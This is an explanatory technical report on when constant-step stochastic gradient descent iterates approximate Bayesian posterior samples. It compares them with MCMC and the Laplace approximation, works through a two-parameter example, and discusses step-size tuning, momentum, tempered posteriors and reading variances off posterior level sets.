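# Stochastic gradient descent as a cheap substitute for MCMC in estimating parameter uncertainty

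## What is a posterior over parameters, and why is it costly to sample?

Fitting a statistical model to data yields best parameter values, but a finite amount of data never determines them exactly. Bayesian statistics describes the remaining uncertainty with a probability distribution over the parameters, called the posterior. The standard way to sample from a posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior. MCMC is accurate if it runs for long enough, which can take a very long time on a large data set.

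Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) searches for the best-fitting parameters instead of sampling from the posterior. It takes many small steps downhill on a loss function, using a small random sample of the data for each step. SGD and its variants train nearly all neural networks. With a fixed step size, SGD ends up moving around the best fit without settling there. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed that under certain conditions, the parameter values it visits can serve as approximate draws from the posterior, with a fraction of the usual computation.

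### From Bayes' rule to a loss function

Suppose a commuter wants to know how often the morning bus runs late. Let θ be the probability of a late bus on any given day, and suppose the bus was late on 7 of the last 10 mornings. The *likelihood* is the probability of those observations for a given θ, here θ⁷(1−θ)³. The *prior* is a distribution expressing what the commuter believed about θ beforehand; take it to be flat, so that every value between 0 and 1 starts out equally plausible. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution of θ once the data are in:

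p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) · p(θ) / p(data)

The posterior peaks at θ = 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so ten mornings cannot rule out a rate of one half.

The denominator is the numerator integrated over every possible θ. For the bus, a standard formula gives 1/1320. Most interesting models have no such formula, and approximating the integral on a grid quickly becomes infeasible. In an example from the DS 595 course notes *MCMC and Variational Inference* (2026), a grid with ten points along each of 15 parameters needs 10¹⁵ evaluations. In practice, then, we can compute the height of the posterior at any chosen θ only up to an unknown constant factor.

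It is easier to work with logarithms. Given N independent data points, Mandt and colleagues assign to each point xₙ the loss −log p(xₙ | θ) − (1/N)·log p(θ), which spreads the prior evenly over the data, and they define L(θ) as the average of these losses. Multiplying by −N and exponentiating recovers likelihood times prior, so that

p(θ | data) ∝ exp(−N·L(θ)),

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". The lowest loss is the highest posterior density. The N in the exponent matters a great deal. A parameter value whose average loss exceeds the minimum by 0.001 is almost as probable as the best one when N = 10, and about 22,000 times less probable when N = 10,000.

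### Curvature and the Gaussian limit

The variance of a parameter is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two parameters is the average product of their differences from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be above or below their means together. For D parameters, these values form a D×D covariance matrix with the variances along the diagonal.

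What determines them is how sharply the loss rises around its minimum θ̂. The Hessian A, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂, measures this. The slope at the minimum is zero, so the first term that matters nearby is quadratic:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀA(θ − θ̂)

Substituting this into exp(−N·L) gives a Gaussian centred on θ̂ with covariance A⁻¹/N. This is the Laplace approximation, which *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) derives the same way for neural networks. The variance is smaller in directions where the loss rises more steeply.

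In the bus example, the approximation is more accurate with more data. The second derivative of the loss at the peak is 1/0.7 + 1/0.3, or 4.76. With 10 mornings (N = 10), this gives a standard deviation of 0.145, which is 11% wider than the true value of 0.131. With 700 late buses in 1,000 mornings, the approximation gives 0.01449 and the true value is 0.01448.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees this improvement for a broad class of models. The improvement occurs because the posterior's width shrinks like 1/√N, so over that width the cubic term that the quadratic formula leaves out is of order N^(−3/2). Multiplied by N, the cubic term still shrinks like 1/√N, while the quadratic term stays the same size.

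*Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (Miller, 2019) proves a version of the theorem for any density proportional to exp(−N·f) times a prior, the form used here. Near its minimum, f must be quadratic up to a cubic remainder whose bound does not grow with N. The Hessian must tend to a positive definite matrix, so the loss curves upward in every direction. Away from the minimum, the loss must stay above its lowest value by some fixed margin, and the prior must be continuous and positive at the limiting optimum. Models that meet such conditions are called *regular*. The model need not be correct, but for a wrong model the theorem gives only the shape of the posterior, and a 95% interval may not cover the best-fitting value in 95% of repeated data sets.

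Posteriors from finite data can be very close to the limit. In *On Markov chain Monte Carlo methods for tall data*, Bardenet, Doucet and Holmes (2015) fitted the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution to 100,000 simulated points, using first normal data, then strongly skewed data that the model could not describe. The Gaussian from the theorem matched the posterior very well in both cases.

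For a regular model with plenty of data and few parameters, it is sensible to compute A⁻¹/N and stop there. The method goes back to Pierre-Simon de Laplace in 1774, but *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) still lists the Hessian as something of a computational bottleneck. The matrix has D(D+1)/2 distinct entries, as Faller and Martin (2025) point out in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, so memory grows as D², and inverting the matrix takes time of order D³. The thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) puts typical parameter counts in the tens of millions or higher. At ten million, the distinct entries alone fill about 200 terabytes at four bytes each. Daxberger and colleagues review approximations that keep only the diagonal of the Hessian, factor it layer by layer, or treat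 just the last layer of a network as uncertain. Each reduces memory and computation by discarding some of the covariances.

### A two-parameter example, and a way to score approximations

One small example will serve throughout. Take two parameters, N = 10,000 data points and the loss

L = ½(θ₁² + 0.04·θ₂²).

A loss like this arises, for instance, in a linear regression with two uncorrelated inputs, the second a fifth the size of the first, when θ₁ and θ₂ measure distance from the best fit. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.04. Dividing its inverse by N gives variances of 0.0001 and 0.0025, so **the posterior standard deviations are 0.01 for θ₁ and 0.05 for θ₂**. Since the loss is exactly quadratic, the posterior is exactly Gaussian, and its contours are ellipses five times as long as they are wide. This problem doesn't require a sampler, but it is a useful test because we can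 compare any method's estimates with the known standard deviations.

Comparing two standard deviations by eye works in two dimensions. In general one wants a single score, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an approximation q and a posterior p, KL(q‖p) is the average of log q(θ) − log p(θ) over draws from q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a Gaussian q with covariance Σ and the same centre as the posterior, Mandt and colleagues write it as

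KL = ½(N·Tr(AΣ) − log|NA| − log|Σ| − D),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and the bars denote determinants. In the running example, if Σ is diagonal too, each direction contributes ½(r − 1 − log r), with r the approximate variance divided by the true one.

KL(q‖p) penalises an approximation more for being too wide than for being too narrow. Suppose q is a circle instead of an ellipse. If its standard deviation is 0.01 in both directions, it is right for θ₁ but five times too narrow for θ₂, and the divergence is 1.13. If its standard deviation is 0.05, it is right for θ₂ but five times too wide for θ₁, and the divergence is 10.4. An approximation chosen to minimise KL(q‖p) therefore tends to be too narrow and understate the uncertainty, which is the worse error for someone who wants reliable error bars.

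### How MCMC samples, and what it pays for

MCMC needs neither the Hessian nor a Gaussian posterior. It produces a long list of parameter values distributed like the posterior, from which we can compute most quantities of interest directly. The spread of the values gives the standard deviations, and sorting them gives intervals. To make a prediction, we average the predictions from the values in the list, as the University of Edinburgh's course note *Computing logistic regression predictions using sampling based methods* does with several plausible fits.

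The oldest MCMC method is the Metropolis algorithm of 1953. Each step proposes a new value θ′ by adding a little Gaussian noise to the current value θ. It then computes the ratio of the posterior density at θ′ to the density at θ, exp(−N[L(θ′) − L(θ)]), in which the unknown constant cancels. If the ratio is at least one, the chain moves to θ′. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays at θ, it records θ again. Moves to a less probable point are therefore accepted less often, in exact proportion to the ratio of the densities. Once the chain has reached the posterior distribution, this makes moves between any two points equally frequent in both directions, so the distribution doesn't change.

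The ratio contains L(θ′), an average over all N data points, so every proposal requires a pass through the whole data set, even if it is rejected. Bardenet and colleagues ran 10,000 iterations on 100,000 points, which took a billion likelihood evaluations for a model with two parameters.

Some of those iterations are also unusable, because a chain usually starts somewhere untypical and needs a run-in period before its draws represent the posterior. No test can prove that this period is over. The common check, which DS 595 describes, is to start several chains in different places and see whether they agree.

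After the run-in, the draws are still correlated because each one is close to the last. If the chain takes τ steps to reach a nearly independent point, n draws carry about as much information as n/τ independent ones, and n/τ is called the *effective sample size*. Neal (2011) explains what determines τ in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*. Steps much longer than the narrowest width of the posterior are mostly rejected, so the chain has to cross the wide direction in short steps. The distance a random walk covers grows only with the square root of the number of steps. In the running example the widths differ by a factor of 5, so a walk with steps of about 0.01 needs around 25 accepted moves to reach a nearly independent point.

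Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids the random walk. It treats θ as the position of a ball rolling without friction on the surface N·L. Each iteration gives the ball a random push, that is, a momentum m drawn from a Gaussian. It then simulates the motion in a series of "leapfrog" steps of length δ:

m ← m − (δ/2)·N∇L(θ), then θ ← θ + δ·m, then m ← m − (δ/2)·N∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss. Exact motion would conserve the total energy H = N·L(θ) + ½|m|². In the simulation the energy drifts slightly, and a final Metropolis test corrects for this by accepting the endpoint with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the change in energy. The narrow direction still limits δ, because the motion becomes unstable when δ exceeds twice the smallest standard deviation, which is 0.02 in the example. But successive steps continue in the same direction, so crossing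 the posterior takes about 5 steps instead of 25.

HMC's advantage over Metropolis is less certain in two dimensions. On a similar two-dimensional problem, Neal found that Metropolis with very large proposed steps did about as well as HMC, although 94% of the proposals were rejected. Such large steps work only when the posterior is tight in a single direction. In a test with 100 parameters of widely varying widths, HMC estimated most of the means with about a tenth of the error of Metropolis for the same computing time. For a simplified family of problems with D parameters, Neal derives that the total computation grows as D² for Metropolis and D^(5/4) for HMC. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (Mukherjee and Vats, 2026) notes that ready-made HMC is now common in statistical software. The usual form is the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which ends each trajectory when it starts to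 double back.

HMC still needs the gradient over all N points at every leapfrog step. A *pass* is one use of every data point in gradient computations. In the running example, a nearly independent draw takes roughly five passes. Estimating a standard deviation to within 10% takes about 50 independent draws, or about 250 passes, and getting within 1% takes a hundred times as many. These are rough estimates for an easy posterior and exclude any run-in.

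### What one SGD step does instead

An SGD step picks S data points at random, the minibatch, averages their individual gradients into an estimate ĝ of the full gradient, and moves a short distance against it:

θ ← θ − ε·ĝ(θ)

On average, ĝ equals the full gradient. Each estimate has a random error with covariance C/S, where C is the covariance of single-example gradients around the full gradient. A step takes S gradient evaluations instead of N, so with N = 10,000 and minibatches of S = 100, one pass through the data is enough for 100 steps.

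SGD saves this computation by giving up every safeguard in the previous methods. It has no acceptance test to correct a bad move. Its randomness comes from which examples land in the minibatch, whereas HMC draws its random pushes from a distribution chosen to make the sampling exact. Textbook SGD shrinks ε over time so that the noise dies out and the iterates settle on θ̂. With ε fixed, the iterates keep moving and have a long-run distribution, but SGD was not designed to make that distribution the posterior. The posterior narrows as 1/√N, yet N does not appear in the update except through the small contribution of the prior. Any agreement between the two distributions has to come from the choice of ε and S, and from how the gradient noise C happens to relate to the curvature A.

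## When do SGD iterates spread out like the posterior?

Start with a model that has a single parameter. Near the minimum its loss is ½aθ², where a is the curvature and θ is the distance from the best fit. An SGD step multiplies θ by 1 − εa, which pulls it back towards zero, and adds minibatch noise with variance ε²c/S, where c is the variance of the single-example gradients. After many steps the iterates reach their *stationary distribution*, the long-run distribution that one more step leaves unchanged. Their variance v then satisfies

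v = (1 − εa)²v + ε²c/S.

The solution is v = εc / (S·a·(2 − εa)). *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves this for Gaussian noise and any εa between 0 and 2. For small steps, v is close to εc/(2Sa).

The posterior variance is 1/(Na). Setting ε = 2S/(Nc) makes the variance of the SGD iterates equal to this for any curvature, so with one parameter SGD can match the posterior's width almost exactly. With more parameters, whether a single step size can match the width in every direction depends on how the gradient noise varies across directions.

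### Four assumptions and the process they lead to

Mandt and colleagues handle any number of parameters by making four assumptions, which they had already set out in a shorter paper, *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016):

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian with covariance C/S. A minibatch gradient is an average of S independent contributions, so the central limit theorem makes this plausible unless S is small.
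2. C is the same everywhere in the region that the iterates visit.
3. The steps are small enough for a continuous-time process to stand in for the sequence of separate steps.
4. The loss in that region is quadratic, ½θᵀAθ, and curves upward in every direction.

Under these assumptions SGD becomes an *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, a random walk with a pull back to a centre:

dθ = −εAθ dt + (ε/√S)·B dW

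Here B is a matrix with BBᵀ = C, dW is Gaussian noise that is independent from one moment to the next, and one unit of time is one SGD step. The pull grows with the distance from the minimum. Without it the walk would spread out forever. With it, the process settles into a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and the covariance Σ of that Gaussian satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S)·C.

The one-parameter argument explains where this comes from. A single step turns the covariance Σ into (I − εA)Σ(I − εA) + (ε²/S)C. Setting the result equal to Σ and dividing by ε gives ΣA + AΣ − εAΣA = (ε/S)C, and the small-step assumption removes the term εAΣA. In coordinates that follow the eigenvectors of A, with curvatures λ₁ to λ_D, the solution is

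Σᵢⱼ = (ε/S)·Cᵢⱼ / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

The variances on the diagonal have the same formula as in the one-parameter case. They depend on the step size ε and minibatch size S only through the ratio ε/S, so halving both leaves the spread unchanged.

The assumptions are most plausible late in a run. Mandt and colleagues describe an early search phase, when the assumptions often fail, then a fairly direct descent through a region where the loss is already approximately quadratic, and finally a phase near the minimum, where the gradient is small and noise dominates the updates. Only iterates from the final phase are useful for measuring uncertainty. They can still be useful when the loss has several minima, because the time SGD takes to escape from one typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it.

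The covariance equation is older than its Bayesian use. *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (Seo, 2026) cites Pflug (1986) for it. Mandt and colleagues added the idea of tuning the stationary distribution towards a posterior. Their argument for the continuous-time limit was partly heuristic.

Later work has made most of this more rigorous. In *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved that the path of SGD around the best fit converges to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process as the data set size N grows and the step size shrinks as a power of N. The result does not require a convex loss or a correct model. Its conditions mainly limit how much the gradients and second derivatives vary between data points.

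For a small fixed step size ε, *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the distance between the stationary distribution and the Gaussian. The bound requires a smooth loss whose curvature stays above some positive value, and noise that has a finite third moment but need not be Gaussian. Seo tightened the bound, showing that the error relative to the iterates' spread shrinks at least as fast as √ε, so quartering the step size halves the guaranteed error. Seo also gives an example that attains this rate, with noise that is uncorrelated from step to step but not independent, so no better bound holds for all the noise the theorem covers. Both papers still assume a form of constant noise, in that the noise does not depend on θ.

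Mandt and colleagues also checked the equation on real data. In one test, they ran a linear regression on ratings of 4,898 wines with 11 features and compared the covariance of the SGD iterates with the equation's solution, entry by entry. The two matched closely. So the equation describes how SGD iterates spread out well, at least on models like this one, but that spread may still not match the posterior's.

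### The step size closest to the posterior

The posterior has covariance A⁻¹/N. To bring Σ as close to it as possible, Mandt and colleagues minimise KL(q‖p), with q the stationary distribution of SGD and p the posterior. In the Gaussian formula for KL given earlier, only the terms ½N·Tr(AΣ) and −½log|Σ| depend on how SGD is tuned, and neither requires solving for Σ. Taking the trace of both sides of the covariance equation gives Tr(AΣ) = (ε/2S)·Tr C. And because Σ is proportional to ε/S, log|Σ| equals D·log(ε/S) plus a constant. Up to a constant, then,

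KL = (N/4)·(ε/S)·Tr C − (D/2)·log(ε/S).

The first term penalises a spread that is too wide and the second a spread that is too narrow. The derivative with respect to ε/S is zero when

ε* = 2SD / (N·Tr C).

When D = 1, this reduces to the one-parameter rule, 2S/(Nc). The step size is inversely proportional to the size of the data set, so ten times as much data requires a step size one tenth as large.

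The formula takes little compute to use because it contains the gradient noise but not the Hessian. Tr C is the sum, over all parameters, of the variance of the single-example gradient. Mandt and colleagues estimate C during the run by comparing the gradient of one example with the average over its minibatch. Estimating only the trace requires just a single running total.

At the KL-optimal step size ε*, N·Tr(AΣ) equals D, so the average loss of the iterates exceeds the minimum by D/(2N), the same as under the posterior. Choosing this step size does not ensure that the excess is divided correctly among the parameter directions.

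One recent application is to *inverse problems*, in which one infers an unknown function from indirect measurements. *Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2025) splits the function into modes, computes SGD's variance in each mode from the exact formula for discrete steps, and tunes the learning rate to bring the result close to the posterior. If the data carry no information about a mode, the method samples that mode directly from the prior. This is sensible because a single step size does worst in flat directions.

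### Equal spread in every direction

A model is *well specified* if some value of its parameters really did generate the data. In that case C is close to A. To see why, start from the fact that probabilities integrate to one, ∫p(x | θ) dx = 1, and differentiate twice with respect to θ:

E[∇² log p] + E[∇ log p · (∇ log p)ᵀ] = 0

With enough data, the first expectation is close to −A, because the loss, apart from the prior term, is the average of −log p. The second is close to C, because the average gradient at the minimum is zero. A and C must therefore be nearly equal.

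In linear regression, for example, the gradient from one data point is proportional to the residual times the input. If one input variable is five times as large as another, the gradients for its coefficient are five times as large and have 25 times the variance, and the loss is 25 times as curved in that direction.

Putting C = A into the covariance equation gives

Σ = (ε/2S)·I.

The curvature cancels because steeper directions have both a stronger pull toward the minimum and proportionally more noise, so **the iterates spread equally in all directions**. The posterior spreads equally only if every direction has the same curvature. This mismatch is the central difficulty with using plain SGD as a sampler, and it occurs when the model is right and all four assumptions hold.

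In the running example the posterior standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.05. Suppose the model is well specified, so that C has the same diagonal entries as A, 1 and 0.04, and the trace is 1.04. With N = 10,000 and S = 100,

ε* = 2·100·2 / (10,000·1.04) ≈ 0.038.

The variance is 0.038/200, or 0.00019, so the standard deviation is 0.0139 in both directions. This is 39% too large for θ₁ and 3.6 times too small for θ₂. An interval for θ₂ meant to contain 95% of the posterior probability contains 41%.

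No other step size solves the problem. The table uses the continuous-time formula:

| Rule for choosing ε | ε | Standard deviation, θ₁ | Standard deviation, θ₂ | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The posterior itself | – | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Match θ₁ | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.13 |
| Minimise KL(q‖p) | 0.038 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 | 0.96 |
| Minimise KL(p‖q) | 0.26 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 4.80 |
| Match θ₂ | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 10.4 |

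Optimal tuning only lowers the divergence from 1.13 to 0.96. The rest comes from a mismatch in shape between the distribution of the iterates and the posterior. When C = A, the smallest achievable divergence is (D/2)·log(λ̄/λ_g), where λ̄ is the arithmetic mean of the curvatures and λ_g is their geometric mean. Here that is log(0.52/0.2) = 0.96. With 100 parameters, half with curvature 1 and half with curvature 0.04, it would be 48.

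The fourth row of the table reverses the direction of the divergence, which Mandt and colleagues treat in an appendix. They find a formula only when A and Σ commute (AΣ = ΣA), which they say is rare in practice. A and Σ do commute in the equal-spread case, because a multiple of the identity commutes with every matrix. The optimal step size is then (2S/ND)·Tr(C⁻¹), nearly seven times as large here.

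Minimising KL(q‖p) sets the variance of the SGD iterates to the harmonic mean of the true posterior variances, which depends mostly on the narrow directions, while minimising KL(p‖q) sets it to the arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the wide ones. The usual choice, KL(q‖p), therefore understates the uncertainty of the parameters that the data determine worst.

The assumptions account for little of the error. With a step size of 0.038, the exact discrete formula gives θ₁ a standard deviation of 0.0140 instead of 0.0139, and θ₂ hardly changes. If the example is a linear regression with Gaussian inputs and residuals of variance 1, the gradient noise varies with θ, but by less than 0.1% on average over the region the iterates visit. The mismatch with the posterior is hundreds of times larger than either effect.

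However, the small-step assumption limits the minibatch size. Since ε* is proportional to S, a minibatch of 1,000 would need steps of 0.38, and the distribution of θ₁ would be 11% wider than the continuous-time formula predicts. For minibatches above about 5,200, the KL-optimal step exceeds 2, which is twice the inverse of the largest curvature, and SGD diverges.

If the model is wrong, C and A are no longer equal, but this does not generally make the iterates spread out more like the posterior. Suppose the variance of the regression noise is actually the square of the first input, while the model assumes a constant variance of 1. If the inputs are independent and Gaussian, the diagonal entries of C become 3 and 0.04, while A and the model's posterior stay the same. The SGD variance for θ₁ is now three times that for θ₂, so the iterates spread most in the direction where the posterior is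 narrowest.

The spread also depends on the units of measurement. If the analyst multiplies the second input by five, its coefficient shrinks to a fifth, both curvatures become 1, and the posterior becomes a circle. SGD with ε = 0.02 then matches the posterior in both directions, and converting back gives the correct 0.05 for the original coefficient. A correct sampler would give equivalent answers in either set of units, because changing units doesn't change what the data imply. The rescaling also suggests a remedy, which is to give each direction its own step size, as preconditioning does.

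Flat directions are slow to sample as well. The pull reduces a displacement by a factor of e in about 1/(ελ) steps, which at ε = 0.038 is 26 steps for θ₁ and 650 for θ₂. One pass through the data allows 100 steps, so this reduction takes 6.5 passes along θ₂. Smaller minibatches don't speed this up. At the KL-optimal step size in a well-specified model, the time in passes is λ̄/(2λ), which doesn't depend on S or N. A smaller minibatch reduces the computation per step but proportionally increases the number of steps needed.

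### Momentum changes the scale only

Most practical SGD includes *momentum*, a running memory of past gradients. In the version that Mandt and colleagues analyse, each step updates a velocity and then moves by it:

v ← (1 − μ)·v − ε·ĝ(θ), then θ ← θ + v

The damping μ lies between 0 and 1, and μ = 1 is plain SGD. The usual "momentum of 0.9" corresponds to μ = 0.1.

One might hope that a ball rolling through the valley would spread further along it, as happens with HMC. To find out, Mandt and colleagues write down how the averages of θθᵀ, θvᵀ and vvᵀ change over time and set the changes to zero. Two conditions remain. The average of vvᵀ equals (ε/2)(ΣA + AΣ), a balance between kinetic and potential energy. And μ times the average of vvᵀ equals (ε²/2S)·C, a balance between the energy that friction removes and the energy that gradient noise supplies. Eliminating the velocity gives

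ΣA + AΣ = (ε/μS)·C.

This is the earlier equation with ε replaced by ε/μ. Momentum multiplies every entry of Σ by the same number, so the shape of Σ doesn't change. With μ = 0.1, the variances in the example would be ten times as large at the same step size, so the optimal step size falls from 0.038 to 0.0038. Both standard deviations are then 0.0139 again.

The covariance of HMC's random momentum draws does not depend on the curvature, whereas SGD's minibatch noise is largest in the directions of highest curvature.

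Even at a fixed ε/μS, the damping μ affects how SGD moves through parameter space. A smaller μ sometimes makes the discrete steps more stable, but a very small one makes successive iterates more strongly correlated.

### Does SGD sample a tempered posterior?

Accounts of this work often make the simpler, stronger claim that constant-step SGD samples from a density proportional to exp(−L/T), with temperature T = ε/(2S). At T = 1/N this density is the posterior. A higher temperature widens it and a lower one narrows it, and either result is called a *tempered posterior*. If the claim held, the shape would always be right, and matching the posterior would only require tuning ε/S until T = 1/N.

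The covariance equation shows when the claim is true. For a quadratic loss, exp(−L/T) is a Gaussian with covariance T·A⁻¹. Substituting this for Σ gives

2T·I = (ε/S)·C,

so C has to be a multiple of the identity: the gradient noise must be equally large in all directions and uncorrelated between them. In a well-specified model C is close to A, so A must be a multiple of the identity too. The claim then holds only when the posterior is a sphere and there is no shape to get wrong.

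Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) state this condition in an appendix to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They study *grokking*, the sudden improvement of a network on new data long after it has fitted its training data, and use the link between SGD and tempered posteriors as motivation. Their derivation starts from a stochastic equation with the correct, direction-dependent noise, but reaches the tempered posterior only "if Σ(θ) ≡ I", where Σ(θ) is the gradient noise covariance, which this report calls C.

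Cullen and colleagues also allow replacing that covariance by its equilibrium value, but a constant covariance is not sufficient, since the claim fails in the running example, where C is constant throughout. Their final density also has a factor of N in the exponent that doesn't follow from the equation before it. These problems don't undermine their main results, which concern the geometry of the loss and do not analyse SGD directly. They list a complete theory connecting SGD to the posterior as an open problem.

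The example shows how badly the claim can fail. The points (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.05) have the same loss, so any density of the form exp(−L/T) makes them equally probable at any temperature T. But SGD with the KL-optimal step size visits the neighbourhood of the first point about 500 times as often as that of the second.

Temperature can be defined separately for each direction as the variance times the curvature. The posterior's temperature is 0.0001 in both directions. SGD's is 0.00019 along θ₁ and 0.0000077 along θ₂, which is too high in the steep direction and much too low in the flat one. Changing ε/S multiplies both SGD temperatures by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 25.

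*Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, a tutorial on Gustav Delius's website, gives a demonstration that seems to support the claim. It fits the mean a and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution to 200 draws from a standard normal, computes the exact posterior on a grid, and runs SGD for 200,000 steps with minibatches of 10. SGD updates log σ instead of σ so that σ stays positive. The step size ε is 2S/N = 0.1, so ε/(2S) = 1/N. The iterates lie neatly over the contours of the posterior, and the tutorial describes the match as excellent.

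The problem is in the derivation before the experiment. It gives a covariance proportional to the identity, as it should for a well-specified model, although the step size is missing from the formula. It then equates this with the covariance of exp(−L/T), which is proportional to the identity only if all the curvatures are equal.

In this model, SGD iterates should spread out much like the posterior. Near the best fit, the loss has a curvature of about 1 for a and 2 for log σ, so the posterior standard deviations are about 1/√200 = 0.071 and 1/√400 = 0.050. SGD should give √(0.1/20) = 0.071 for both, which is right for a but 41% too wide for log σ. This error is easy to miss on a plot of two-dimensional densities, because SGD's circle looks much like the posterior's ellipse, which is 1.4 times as long as it is wide.

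The formula of Mandt and colleagues would give a smaller step, 2·10·2/(200·3) = 0.067, and a standard deviation of 0.058 for both parameters. This is 18% too narrow for a and 15% too wide for log σ, errors that many users would accept. The errors are this small because the curvatures differ only by a factor of two. When they differ by a factor of 25, as in the running example, the tutorial's rule ε = 2S/N gives the correct standard deviation for θ₁ but one that is five times too small for θ₂.

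## How does a level set of the posterior give a parameter's variance?

In the running example, SGD with the KL-optimal step size gives θ₂ a standard deviation of 0.0139 instead of 0.05. The spread of the iterates is wrong, but the full-data loss L at each iterate depends only on θ, not on how SGD got there. Since the log posterior is −N·L plus a constant, these losses give correct values of the log posterior up to that constant. We can then use level sets to get variances from these values.

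A *level set* contains all parameter values whose log posterior is at most c below its peak. The edge of this set is called a contour. A drop of c in the log posterior corresponds to a rise of c/N in the average loss. With N = 10,000, the level set for c = ½ contains every θ whose average loss is within 0.00005 of the minimum.

### From a contour to a standard deviation

Let V = A⁻¹/N be the covariance of a Gaussian posterior, and u = θ − θ̂ the displacement from the peak. The log posterior at u is ½uᵀV⁻¹u below its maximum, so the level set is the ellipsoid

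uᵀV⁻¹u ≤ 2c.

To find how far it reaches along parameter i, use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

uᵢ² ≤ Vᵢᵢ · (uᵀV⁻¹u)

for every u, with equality when u is proportional to the i-th column of V. Inside the level set the bracket is at most 2c. The largest displacement hᵢ is therefore √(2c)·√Vᵢᵢ, and

Vᵢᵢ = hᵢ² / (2c).

**The level set extends √(2c) standard deviations to either side of the peak**. A drop of ½ in the log posterior gives one standard deviation, and a drop of 2 gives two. Cowan and Lista (2025), in *Statistics*, a review of methods for high-energy physics, give the same rule and note that it holds for any number of parameters.

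The drop in the running example is 5,000θ₁² + 200θ₂². It equals ½ at θ₁ = 0.01 on one axis and at θ₂ = 0.05 on the other, and these values are the two standard deviations. The contour for c = 2 is twice as large in both directions and gives the same variances.

You can also get the covariances from the contour. At the point where θᵢ is largest, another parameter θⱼ is displaced from the peak by uⱼ = hᵢVᵢⱼ/Vᵢᵢ, so Vᵢⱼ = uⱼhᵢ/(2c). One extreme point per parameter therefore gives the whole matrix. For two parameters with correlation ρ, the c = ½ ellipse touches the vertical line one standard deviation to the right of the peak at a height of ρ standard deviations of θ₂ relative to the peak.

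### How much of the posterior a contour encloses

Any c can be used to find a standard deviation, but a region that contains 95% of the posterior needs a particular c, which grows with the number of parameters, D. Twice the drop in the log posterior from its peak is a sum of D squared standard normal variables, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom. For two parameters, the enclosed probability is 1 − e^(−c), which reaches 95% at c = 2.996.

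| Parameters D | Probability inside c = ½ | c for a 95% region | Half-width of the 95% region, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 3.00 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 3.91 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 9.15 | 4.28 |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁰ | 62.2 | 11.2 |

An interval read off a contour can be converted to a variance only if the contour's threshold c is known. A joint 95% region extends further along each parameter than a 95% interval on that parameter alone. With two parameters, it extends ±2.45 standard deviations, a range that contains 98.6% of each parameter's posterior. Dividing the half-width by 1.96, as for a 95% interval on one parameter, therefore overstates the standard deviation by 25%. With 100 parameters, the same mistake overstates it almost sixfold.

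### Full extent and slice

A tempting shortcut is to hold all the other parameters at their best values and move only θᵢ until the log posterior has dropped by c. This measures a slice through the peak instead of the full extent of the level set. Along the slice the drop is ½N·Aᵢᵢ·uᵢ², so the two methods give different variances:

- The full extent gives (A⁻¹)ᵢᵢ/N, the *marginal* variance, which is the uncertainty about θᵢ when the other parameters are unknown too.
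- The slice gives 1/(N·Aᵢᵢ), the *conditional* variance, which is the uncertainty that would remain if someone revealed the exact values of the others.

A slice that holds one parameter fixed gives the other's conditional standard deviation, which is √(1−ρ²) times the marginal one when the two parameters have correlation ρ. The slice therefore understates the marginal standard deviation by 56% at ρ = 0.9 and by 86% at ρ = 0.99.

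The difference between the marginal and conditional variances can be small. Minton (2024), in *Guessing what a landscape looks like by feeling the curves beneath our feet*, fits a line to nine simulated points and reports the Hessian of the log-likelihood and its inverse. The intercept has a marginal variance of 0.0336 and a conditional variance of 0.0292, and its correlation with the slope is −0.36, so a slice would understate its standard deviation by only 7%. Minton also maps the contours on a 601 × 601 parameter grid. They look much like the ones the Hessian implies, but the grid takes 361,201 likelihood evaluations, whereas the optimiser reached the peak after 79 evaluations of the likelihood and 36 of its gradient.

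In the running example, the slice and the full extent agree because the axes of the ellipse line up with the parameter axes. Rewriting the model in terms of φ₁ = (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 and φ₂ = (θ₂ − θ₁)/√2 turns the ellipse by 45 degrees. Each new parameter has a marginal standard deviation of 0.036 and a conditional standard deviation of 0.0139, and the correlation between them is 0.92.

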